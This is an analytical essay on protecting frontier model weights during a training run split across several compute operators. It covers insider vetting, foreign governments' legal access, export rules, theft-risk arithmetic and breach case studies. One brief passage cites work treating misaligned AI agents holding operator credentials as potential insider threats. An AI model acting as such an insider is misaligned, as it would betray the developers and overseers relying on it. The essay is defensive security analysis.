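Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, had access through his job to confidential information about the company's AI data centers. In May 2022 he began copying files to a personal account, and he continued for almost a year. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarizes his 2024 indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google's software for detecting data theft allegedly missed the uploads.

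Ding was also in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and later started his own. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors during the trip. Prosecutors alleged that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

The material Ding took included details of Google's chips and of the software that coordinates thousands of them. The published accounts of the charges do not mention model weights. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding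 too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret convictions stood. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that he was sentenced on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing.

A background check on Ding in 2019 could hardly have found a plan that seems to have begun three years later. Rescreening might have missed it too, because all the uploads took place within 346 days, less than the 13 months between checks at SenL-5. The draft's duties to report foreign contacts, second jobs and travel cover much of what Ding was doing, but they depend on the employee to report it. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching him, for example by comparing his badge records with his laptop's location. His sentence also matters for deterrence,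 because a technician who looks at it may expect a much lighter punishment than the 10-year maximum.

Government clearances have failed in similar ways. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked for contractors of the US National Security Agency (NSA), partly as a system administrator. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents. He said he wanted to expose mass surveillance, a motive that a search for debts or foreign contacts would not reveal. The NSA already had some of the most thorough vetting in the world, and its director, Keith Alexander, responded by limiting access, with a two-person rule for system administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent.

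These cases are arguably a biased sample, because the news rarely covers applicants who failed a check or who read the disclosure form and decided not to apply. The cases are good evidence of how vetting fails, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it succeeds. The public record also omits thieves who were never caught, so it can't show whether vetting stops most insiders or only a few.

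### Five employers with separate files

In the five-operator run, each company vets its own staff, and a thief can apply to whichever one checks least. Someone rejected by one operator may get a job at another, since the first is unlikely to tell the second. US nuclear power plants also have different owners, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets common rules for access to them, including criminal history checks for people who may enter unescorted. Data centers that train AI models have no equivalent, so the developer would have to write a common standard into all five contracts.

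Local law may prevent the operators from applying that standard in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues leave unresolved how to judge whether checks on people outside the United States are equivalent, and whether close monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get written consent before it collects fingerprints or face scans, including those used for door locks. In the European Union, a private employer may process criminal records only where the law specifically allows it, so an operator there might have to rely more on interviews and escorts.

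Privacy law is also one reason the developer may never see an operator's vetting files. All five operators could use the same vetting company, which would investigate each applicant once, with the applicant's consent, and tell the operators and the developer only whether that person had passed. If an operator refuses, the developer can at least ask how many people it has vetted and how many it has rejected. The developer should ask to see how the checks work if an operator has vetted 300 people and rejected none, although the operator may have been lucky with its applicants.

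Contractors are harder to keep track of. A repair firm sends whoever is free that day, and an electrician may work at several sites in a month. The developer can require a list of approved contractors and an escort for anyone not on it. It can also require that one of the two people in the two-person rule be from its own staff, perhaps one of the resident inspectors described earlier. A thief would then need an accomplice at the other company, and an operator's managers could not order both people to ignore a theft.

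The warning signs are also spread across companies. According to NIST's guidance, some insiders behave badly at work before they steal, for instance by showing continuing resentment or getting into conflicts with colleagues. The operator's managers would see this, while the developer might see only an unusual login. Each company needs a named contact so that the two can combine such facts quickly.

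Most staff who come under suspicion will be innocent, and a company that can only fire them or ignore the warning will probably ignore most warnings. Operators therefore need a response mild enough to use often. The contract could let the developer remove anyone from its part of the building without proving misconduct, and the operator would move that person to another customer's machines at the same pay.

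None of this vetting covers AI agents that hold an operator's credentials, but Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that security teams will increasingly have to treat AI systems as potential insiders. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models as an insider threat but leave specific countermeasures to later versions of the draft.

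## Which country's law the operators answer to

When a developer decides which countries its operators may come from, it also decides where it can get a remedy if an operator steals the weights, and which governments can order an operator to hand over data or let officials into the building. The developer and operator can settle where to seek a remedy in their contract. CoreWeave and OpenAI chose New York law, and other companies agree to have arbitrators in London or Singapore decide their disputes. However, a contract cannot remove a government's power over a company on its territory.

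A developer may have no remedy after a compelled handover. Both CoreWeave contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, so obeying a valid order would not breach them. The order may also forbid the operator from telling the developer. A careful developer would have each operator promise to challenge any order it can and to give notice whenever the law allows. A challenge gains time, but the operator still has to obey if it loses.

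### Location, ownership and staff

A government can reach an operator in three ways. If the machines are on its territory, its officials can get a warrant and seize the disks. If the operator's parent company is in the country, the government can order the parent to retrieve data that a subsidiary holds abroad. It can also pressure its own citizens who work for an operator in another country, particularly if they have family at home.

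These often point to different countries. Nscale, for example, is a British company whose capacity for Anthropic is in West Virginia. Suppose the five operators in the joint run are spread out as follows:

| Machines | Parent company | Governments with a legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | United States | United States |
| West Virginia | United Kingdom | United States, United Kingdom |
| France | United States | France, United States, possibly other EU states |
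| Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates, possibly the United States |
| Japan | Japan | Japan, possibly the United States |

At least five governments have a way to obtain a full copy of the weights, and a sixth could gain one through a technician's citizenship. If all five sites and parent companies were American, the table would list only the United States.

### What the laws allow

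The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known law that applies based on who owns the operator. Its key provision, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Congress passed the act after a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that Microsoft did not have to produce data it kept on a server in Ireland.

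The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper defending the act, lists the act's limits. To get the contents of an account, investigators must persuade an independent judge that the account probably contains evidence of a specific crime, and they may not collect data in bulk. If disclosure would break another country's law, US courts weigh both countries' interests. The act covers a foreign company only if US courts have jurisdiction over it, which depends largely on how much business the company has deliberately directed at the United States.

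It is unclear whether the act covers weights on rented machines. The white paper quotes a definition of remote computing as a service offered "to the public", and an operator that rents a whole building to one developer may fall outside it. Congress also did not define "possession, custody, or control", and *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) starts from that gap. On bare metal, an operator might have the disks but not the passwords. These doubts would help the developer only with machines abroad, because investigators could get an ordinary search warrant for a building in Texas.

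A criminal investigation is an unlikely way for a government to acquire a frontier model. Intelligence powers are more worrying because they don't require a crime. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government compel companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended it to many companies that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A French developer could be a lawful target under Section 702, but an American one could not.

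China's intelligence powers are much broader on paper. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under Article 16, officers with the right documents may enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files. Article 17 lets them requisition buildings and install equipment there. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution. Officers must respect people's lawful rights and not leak trade secrets, but the law does not require them to show a judge evidence of a crime. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the law makes clear that the agencies support the state's economic interests. Those interests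 could easily include a valuable commercial model.

How far the law applies outside China is disputed. Lawyers for the Chinese technology company Huawei have argued that it does not bind the company's foreign subsidiaries. Even if they are right, a subsidiary that refused to comply would need its parent company in China to accept the refusal.

European governments have their own powers over data abroad. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect in August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. The provider normally has 10 days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The power covers only criminal cases, and a judge must issue or approve any order for the contents of files. But the regulation defines contents as almost any digital data, so it covers model weights more clearly than the CLOUD Act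 does. The U.S. Department of Justice lists France, Ireland, Spain and the United Kingdom among the countries that claim authority over data stored abroad.

### Microsoft's testimony in France

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath about data that Microsoft held for schools, town halls and other public bodies. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not guarantee this data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, he said Microsoft would have to provide the data if a valid order required it, but that no European company or public body had been affected so far.

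In May 2026, another French inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the same point, also under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the questioning, asked several times whether the companies would have to hand over data once they had lost every appeal. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, replied that Microsoft challenges such orders in court and often cannot comply for technical reasons. She added that Microsoft had no case of handing over a public body's data, and one involving a private company in the past three years. Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, answered more directly that Google cooperates with judges in every country where it operates, even when the data it provides is unusable.

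Amazon's Arnaud David said the company had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, doubted that companies could report exact numbers when some US orders are secret. He said that if the answers were complete, the CLOUD Act and FISA would serve no purpose.

The companies' strongest argument was that a provider can't hand over what it can't read. De Bilbao gave confidential computing and customer-held keys as examples of ways to keep data unreadable to the provider. An operator in the five-operator run can't make that argument, because its machines hold readable weights throughout training. It can only promise to fight the order in court.

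### What a sovereign cloud changes

Companies use the word "sovereign" for clouds that are supposed to be beyond the reach of foreign governments, but these clouds differ in who owns and controls them. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology. Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control. The defense company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology and gives Google an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, is physically separate from the company's other data centers, and is run by European staff.

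The important difference between Amazon's European cloud and S3NS is ownership. A US order to Amazon could cover data in its European cloud if Amazon legally controls that data, and Amazon would argue that its systems prevent it from reading the data. Google does not have that legal control over S3NS. In December 2025, S3NS met the requirements of SecNumCloud, the French government's security qualification for clouds that hold sensitive data. Geraud de Lescazes told the Assemblée nationale that Google itself could not qualify because it is an American company with American capital.

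S3NS has a French owner, Thales, but still depends on Google's software, and the US government could restrict the software's export or try to make Google tamper with an update. French courts and intelligence agencies also have full authority over S3NS, and the French state is Thales's largest shareholder. A French developer that mainly fears the US government might well accept this arrangement. An American developer would gain very little from it, because US authorities can order the developer itself to hand over its weights wherever they are stored. Using S3NS would also put those weights within reach of the French government.

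### Security promises between governments

Governments can negotiate over their powers to demand data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia, which let each side's investigators send orders for data directly to the other side's providers. Foreign orders under these agreements may not target Americans or people in the United States. This gives an American developer some protection, but the agreements are meant to make it easier for investigators to get data, and each government keeps its other powers to demand it.

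An assurance agreement has the opposite aim, which is to keep technology secure once it is in a foreign data center. The main example is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies backed the deal with the agreement, a binding commitment to security and responsible use that they drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

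Smith described some of the terms to Reuters in May 2024. The safeguards were meant to protect Microsoft's technology and to stop Chinese organizations from using it to train AI systems. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London without relying on UAE courts. Microsoft was still working out how to protect model weights, and one option was a separate area of the data center with tighter physical access.

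London arbitration is a sensible way to provide remedies, because Microsoft could enforce an award against G42's assets in many countries. But it would not prevent the UAE government from ordering G42 to provide access to a machine, and that government's national security adviser is G42's chairman.

Microsoft polices G42's promises under their agreement, and the US Commerce Department enforces the conditions on export licenses for the chips. The companies announced the agreement without publishing its text, so outsiders could not tell how often anyone would inspect the sites or what would count as a violation. By November 2025 Microsoft had received US licenses to ship the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. It said it was using its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, all of them already released. It did not mention training an unreleased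 model there.

The US government's main leverage is the supply of chips. The UAE wants many more of them for a 5-gigawatt AI campus that the two countries announced in May 2025, and it could lose them if it were caught stealing a model. That risk is a strong deterrent to diverting chips, because missing hardware is easy to notice, but a weaker one to copying weights, because copying leaves every chip in place.

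Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technical checks that are not yet ready. In their example, inspectors count chips and install cameras to make sure no chips leave the building. These measures would do little to stop someone from copying weights.

### US export rules

Export rules determine which operators can get advanced chips. Since October 2023, companies have needed a US license to ship the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and dozens of other countries. They also need one to supply any company headquartered in China, even if its data center is elsewhere. A developer that vets operators' ownership will therefore check some of the same things as the US government.

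In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export control written specifically for model weights. It would have required licenses to send abroad the weights of closed models trained using 10²⁶ or more operations. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries would have been eligible for exemptions. The rule would also have extended the chip controls to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

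The Commerce Department has since relaxed some chip controls. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, and their shipments to China may not exceed half of what they sell to American customers. Sales to Gulf companies have also grown. In November 2025 the department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

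Abandoning the Diffusion Rule removed the general license requirement for weights, but the department can still impose a requirement on a single company by letter. This is a particular danger for a multinational joint run because the sites exchange updates constantly. A new rule could make the next exchange illegal when the foreign operators already hold full copies of the weights. The developer could stop sending updates, but it would have to rely on the operators or their governments to delete those copies.

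### Consortia within one country and across several

A large advantage of keeping all five operators in the developer's home country is that no other government gains legal access, provided that the operators' owners are domestic too. The home government can already give orders to the developer. The developer also deals with one set of privacy laws, and the operators' staff may be eligible for the same clearances. Foreign spies can still recruit employees at any of the sites, but a foreign state cannot simply send officials there.

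In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in partnership with private companies. The partnership would concentrate training at facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield argues that it could be more secure and legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or individual states. Belfield and RAND both expect the highest security levels to require help from intelligence agencies, which an allied project could presumably get more easily. His proposals depend on training remaining concentrated in very large data centers, and he says advances in distributed training would weaken the case for them.

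*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of middle-sized AI powers, without the United States or China. Under the proposal, members might begin by renting computing power from foreign companies but would keep this to a minimum, because a foreign provider might fail to protect data and algorithms, insert vulnerabilities, manipulate a model's behavior or cut off access during a political dispute. According to the memo, better hardware security could reduce these risks by making it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the hardware.

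The Oxford memo treats foreign providers as the main danger and says little about how members would protect a model from one another. It suggests that some members' data centers could train a model together across borders. With the usual method of joint training, each host country would have a full copy of the model within reach of its own intelligence agencies. Military allies can still be business rivals, so a member could still have reason to take the jointly funded model for one of its own companies.

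The best argument for a multinational consortium is that if every copy of a very capable model is in one country, that country's government can seize it, stop its training or decide who may use it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. They worry that countries that depend on either could have their data copied or their access to AI restricted. They also argue that a group of states with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else.

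This is a serious objection to relying on a single jurisdiction, but keeping full copies in several countries is a poor answer to it. If the weights are in five countries, no single government can destroy or withhold the model, but any of the five can secretly take it and use it as it likes. Protection against losing access matters greatly to a country that fears being cut off. For a developer trying to keep its model closed, the extra copies add risk and bring almost no benefit. Sending copies abroad also doesn't free an American developer from US control.

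A better compromise is to let countries that don't hold the weights share in decisions. The memo by Abecassis and colleagues calls for fewer core facilities than member states, though in order to bring enough talent together. Members without a facility could vote on how to use the model and could station inspectors where it is kept. The host government could ignore the vote and order the inspectors out, but the other members would at least know that it had done so.

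## How the risk grows with the number of operators

Every full copy of the weights gives a thief another chance, whichever country it is in. Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the copy at one particular operator within a year, so the chance that this copy stays safe is 1 − *p*. If *n* operators have equal and independent risks, the chance that all the copies stay safe is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

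1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2 percent, the yearly risk is 2 percent with one operator, 9.6 percent with five and 18.3 percent with ten. Nobody knows the real values, so the inputs in this section are illustrative unless a source is named. When *p* is small, the total is only slightly less than *n* times *p*. For five operators together to be as safe as one operator at 2 percent, each would have to cut its own risk to 0.4 percent.

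Two percent is close to what Habryka's guess implies, since his 6 percent for the three big cloud companies together is about 2 percent for each. But he was guessing about attempts ordered by management, so his figure leaves out hackers and employees acting alone.

The risk depends as much on how long operators hold the weights as on how many operators there are. Five operators that each hold a copy for three months have a combined theft risk of about 2.5 percent, if thieves try equally hard all year. The developer loses the benefit of short holding periods if an operator keeps an old checkpoint or goes on to serve the finished model.

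The formula works well for separate dangers, such as a dishonest technician at each site, but less well for a single attacker who can make only one attempt. That attacker will pick the easiest target, so adding another equally secure operator doesn't change the risk. An attacker who can keep trying gets five chances instead of one, which brings the risk back toward the formula's figure.

### One weak operator

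Real operators will differ. If four of them have a yearly risk of 1 percent and the fifth has a risk of 10 percent, the total is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 = 13.5 percent

Without the fifth operator, the total risk would be 3.9 percent. If the developer needs that operator's machines, it should spend its security budget there first. Halving the fifth operator's risk lowers the total to 8.7 percent, while halving the risk at all four others lowers it only to 11.8 percent.

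This assumes that the developer knows which operator is weak. If one in ten operators that pass its vetting is weak, a consortium of five has a 41 percent chance of including at least one, and a consortium of ten has a 65 percent chance.

### Shared software and suppliers

The operators' risks are unlikely to be fully independent. All five may run the same faulty software or buy network cards from the same supplier. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause like this leads to a theft within a year, and let *p* now cover only the causes that are separate for each operator. The total risk is

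*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Adding a shared cause with a 1 percent chance to the five operators' separate risks of 2 percent raises the total risk from 9.6 to 10.5 percent. But a shared cause may instead account for part of each operator's existing 2 percent. In the table, each operator's risk stays at about 2 percent, and the part that comes from a shared cause varies.

| Operators | None of the risk shared | Half shared | All shared |
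|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 2.0% |

For a given risk per operator, the consortium is safer if its operators use the same software, because their failures are then more likely to coincide. A thief needs only one copy of the model, so five failures at once are no worse than one. Each additional product adds another way for the model to leak, even though engineers often use different suppliers to keep a single fault from stopping everything. A developer may therefore do better to require one well-tested set of software at all five sites.

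However, a product used at every site attracts more attackers, which raises *c*. Shared causes are also more dangerous in designs that force a thief to breach several operators, because one shared fault could defeat the whole design.

Attackers target shared suppliers. Australia's national cyber security center (ACSC, 2017) described break-ins at managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computer systems. One break-in can give an attacker access to many customers. In early 2017, the center helped a construction company after an attacker installed malware through an account the company had created for its provider.

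### Counting people

Someone has to carry out a theft, so it can be more informative to count the people who could do it than the companies they work for. If *N* people can each copy the weights alone, and each does so at a small yearly rate λ, the chance of a theft within a year is

1 − exp(−λ*N*)

This adapts the earlier formula to many people who each pose a tiny risk. Under this formula, 200 people at one operator pose the same total risk as 40 people at each of five operators, and adding operators raises the risk only because it adds people.

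The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's security policy, which excluded "sophisticated" insiders from its promises, was partly about how many people that term covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought that most of the people who met the definition were Anthropic's own staff. Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant to someone planning a crime, and that the count should include everyone who could reach the machines, physically or over the network. He later wrote that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both opportunity and motive.

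Both estimates were rough, and neither man published a count. Habryka's question is the right one for this formula, but the answer depends on the operator's technology, because a system like Amazon's Nitro can stop many of the people who reach a machine from copying anything. At low rates, the higher estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 people implies 20 to 60 times the risk of the lower estimate of 50 to 100.

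### Grimes's estimates of how often people leak

There is little evidence on how often people with access steal, but *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated something similar, how often people reveal a secret that they share with many others. In that paper's model, one person is enough to end the secrecy, as in a training run where operators hold full copies of the AI model.

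Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. For each one, he took the largest plausible number of people involved and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out. He then calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with those assumptions.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
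| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

If insiders stole weights at the rates at which these people leaked secrets, the yearly risk would be:

| Rate | 50 people | 100 people | 2,000 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
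| Grimes's highest | 1.2% | 2.4% | 39% | 52% |

Even if everyone agreed that 2,000 people could copy the weights, the risk could be from under 1 percent to 39 percent. A whistleblower's motives are very different from a thief's, so the true risk could easily lie outside this range.

Grimes's critics doubt that his figures are reliable even for leaks. Robbins, in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), points out that Grimes had only three cases and guessed how many people were involved in each. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire workforce, when perhaps only hundreds of people, or even tens, knew about the program. Robbins also found a calculus error that made the chance that a secret had already come out fall as the people who knew it died. The error did not affect cases in which the number of people stays constant. Grimes corrected the general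 formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) but kept his lowest leak rate.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) makes the more serious objection that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Leaving out the secrets that people kept makes the estimated leak rate too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them, but answers that they did at least work for the institutions involved.

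The same arithmetic applies when an operator's managers order a theft and need their helpers to keep quiet. At Grimes's highest rate, the chance that any of ten helpers would talk within five years is only 1.2 percent, too low for any penalty to deter the theft in Habryka's example. If each helper had a 1 percent chance of talking every year, that chance would be 39 percent. A reward for whistleblowers might make a big difference if it raised the rate that much.

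### Links between sites

The sites in a joint run also have to exchange gradients. If each of *n* sites connects directly to all the others, the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If every operator connects directly to every other, five operators need 10 links and ten need 45. Somebody has to configure and guard both ends of each link. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) warns that a company that connects its network to another organization's takes on that organization's weaknesses.

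An intruder who has breached one operator that holds a full copy of the model needs the links to other operators only to sabotage the run. For theft, the links matter mainly as extra places to break in. If each link adds a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the total yearly risk rises from 9.6 to 10.5 percent for five operators and from 18.3 to 21.9 percent for ten.

A developer can avoid most of these links by running a hub. Each site sends its gradient to the developer's own machines, which average all the gradients and send back the result. Five operators then need only five links, and none has to let another into its network. (A ring, in which each site passes data to its neighbor, also needs only five, but it connects the operators to one another.)

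A hub is most practical when exchanges are rare, as with DiLoCo. If the sites exchange gradients every few seconds, the hub has to receive and send five models' worth of data each time, and the run stops if the hub fails. The developer also has to own the hub's machines, because if it rents them, their operator becomes a sixth company that can read every update.

### Why operators may spend too little on security

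So far *p* has been a fixed number, but an operator can lower it by spending more on security. Whether that spending is worthwhile may depend on what the other operators do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags that other airlines have accepted. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag transferred from another airline.

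Kunreuther and Heal give an example with two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of a bomb in its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 20 percent chance of a bomb in a transferred bag. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. Screening saves an airline an average of 100 if the other airline also screens, but only 80 if it doesn't, because one time in five a bomb arrives anyway. Each airline therefore wants to do whatever the other does. If both screen, each pays 95, and if neither does, each expects to lose 280. In the published version of the paper, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that identical companies face this all-or-nothing choice over a wide range of costs and risks.

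The problem is worse in a computer network where one unprotected machine can endanger all the others. With the same numbers and five members, a member that invests alone saves only 41, and the saving approaches zero as the network grows.

An operator in a joint run faces this problem only if it loses something when another operator leaks the model. That could happen if the developer cancels the whole run, or if nobody can tell which copy the thief took. Even then, the effect is small at the risks assumed here. If the other four operators each have a 2 percent risk of leaking the model in a given year, there is a 92 percent chance that none of them does, so an operator's own precautions keep 92 percent of their value. The others would each need a 20 percent risk for that share to fall to 41 percent. The liability caps described earlier probably do more to discourage spending on precautions.

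In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian studies groups whose safety depends on the member who makes the least effort, just as a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than that point, so the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security for everyone. When costs differ, a larger group is less reliable because it is more likely to include a member for whom security is expensive, though size makes no difference in the model if all members are identical. His model is a good argument for a small consortium of similar operators.

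An admission rule solves much of the problem, because each operator then knows that the others have invested too. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags from airlines that don't. A consortium can likewise refuse to send model updates to a site that has failed an inspection.

The developer can also pay part of the members' security costs. In the airline example, a subsidy of just over 15 makes screening worthwhile whatever the other airline does. In the five-member network, the subsidy would have to be about 54. Fining members that don't invest by the same amount would also work. Heal and Kunreuther describe conditions under which investment by a few members can lead the rest to invest, so the developer may not have to subsidize everyone.

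Varian's results also show that making members of a weakest-link group pay for any failure does not generally lead to the right amount of effort. A negligence rule, under which a member pays only if it fell short of a set standard of care, can do so. The developer should therefore specify the precautions in each contract and fine any operator that inspectors catch skipping them, so that the developer doesn't have to prove which copy a thief took. A bonus that all five operators share if the model doesn't leak would be a mistake, because it would give them the same problem as the airlines.

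### The F-35's Australian subcontractor

In July 2016 hackers broke into a 50-person Australian aerospace company and stole about 30 gigabytes of data, including restricted information about the F-35 fighter jet. According to iTnews, the company was four levels of subcontracting below the main contractors. It had passed vetting under US arms export rules to work on US military projects, but Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, which investigated the theft, said this vetting was not particularly thorough. The company had one IT employee, and every machine had the same administrator name and password. The hackers got in through an outdated helpdesk server reachable from the internet.

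The theft fits the idea that attackers look for the weakest holder. ACSC says attackers often target defense contractors for information that would be hard to get from better-protected government networks. The theft also shows that *n* can be much larger than the number of companies a customer has contracts with. If 1,000 suppliers each had a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 63 percent. In a joint run, a developer should count every company that stores a copy of the weights, including any that keeps backups for an operator.

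However, the hackers got only the data this one subcontractor held. Abbott's *Just One of 734* reports that the Australian government emphasized the data was commercially sensitive but not classified. An equally careless operator with a full copy of the model would lose the whole model.

### DigiNotar

Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 a browser generally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on its list, so its users depended on every one of those authorities. A joint training run is very similar if a breach at one operator is enough to compromise the run.

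In the summer of 2011, a hacker took control of all the certificate servers at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 false certificates, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. One of them was for Google. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* explains that it let the attacker impersonate Google to any browser that trusted the certificate. Attackers used it to intercept the connections of Google users in Iran, at almost 300,000 internet addresses. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports traces of the attack from as early as June 17, more than a month before anyone detected it.

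Perfect security on Google's own machines would not have prevented this. A developer is similarly exposed if four of its operators have excellent security and the fifth does not.

The aftermath of a model theft would be worse for a developer. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, which made the false ones useless, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011. A developer can expel an operator just as quickly, but it can't disable a stolen model. False certificates are also easier to detect, because an attacker has to show them to other people's browsers, while a thief can run a stolen model in private.

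DigiNotar and the Australian subcontractor show how one weak member can expose everyone else. They are well known because they failed, so they are not evidence of how often that happens.

### Arguments that more operators can be safe

A large cloud company may protect the weights better than the developer could, because it has guarded data centers for many years and the developer may be building its first. If the developer's own site had a yearly risk of 10 percent, moving the run to five operators at 1 percent each would cut the risk to 4.9 percent.

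This is a good argument for hiring an excellent operator but a weaker one for hiring five, because using only the best operator would be safer still if it had enough machines. It also applies less well to neoclouds, given the weaknesses that SemiAnalysis found in its tests. The developer's own staff and accounts can usually reach the weights wherever the machines are. If they add a risk of 5 percent and each operator carries a risk of 2 percent, the total is 6.9 percent with one operator and 14.1 percent with five. If they add 10 percent, the totals are 11.8 and 18.6 percent. A developer with poor security of its own therefore has more reason to fix that before worrying about the number of operators.

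Members of a consortium can also watch one another. An operator that detects an attack can warn the other four, and competitors have a motive to report each other's lapses. In the Australian case, another organization alerted the authorities to the break-in. It had known since July, but legal and regulatory procedures delayed the warning until November. Operators may also be reluctant to tell a competitor about their own breaches.

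If five operators each have a 2 percent risk of theft, monitoring one another would have to prevent about four out of five thefts to make the group as safe as one such operator. That seems unlikely for thefts by insiders. A technician may need only half an hour to steal the model, so a warning from another company would probably come too late.

### The missing base rate

Nobody can check these figures against experience, because there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights from a compute provider. The nearest example is probably from January 2024, when the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model.

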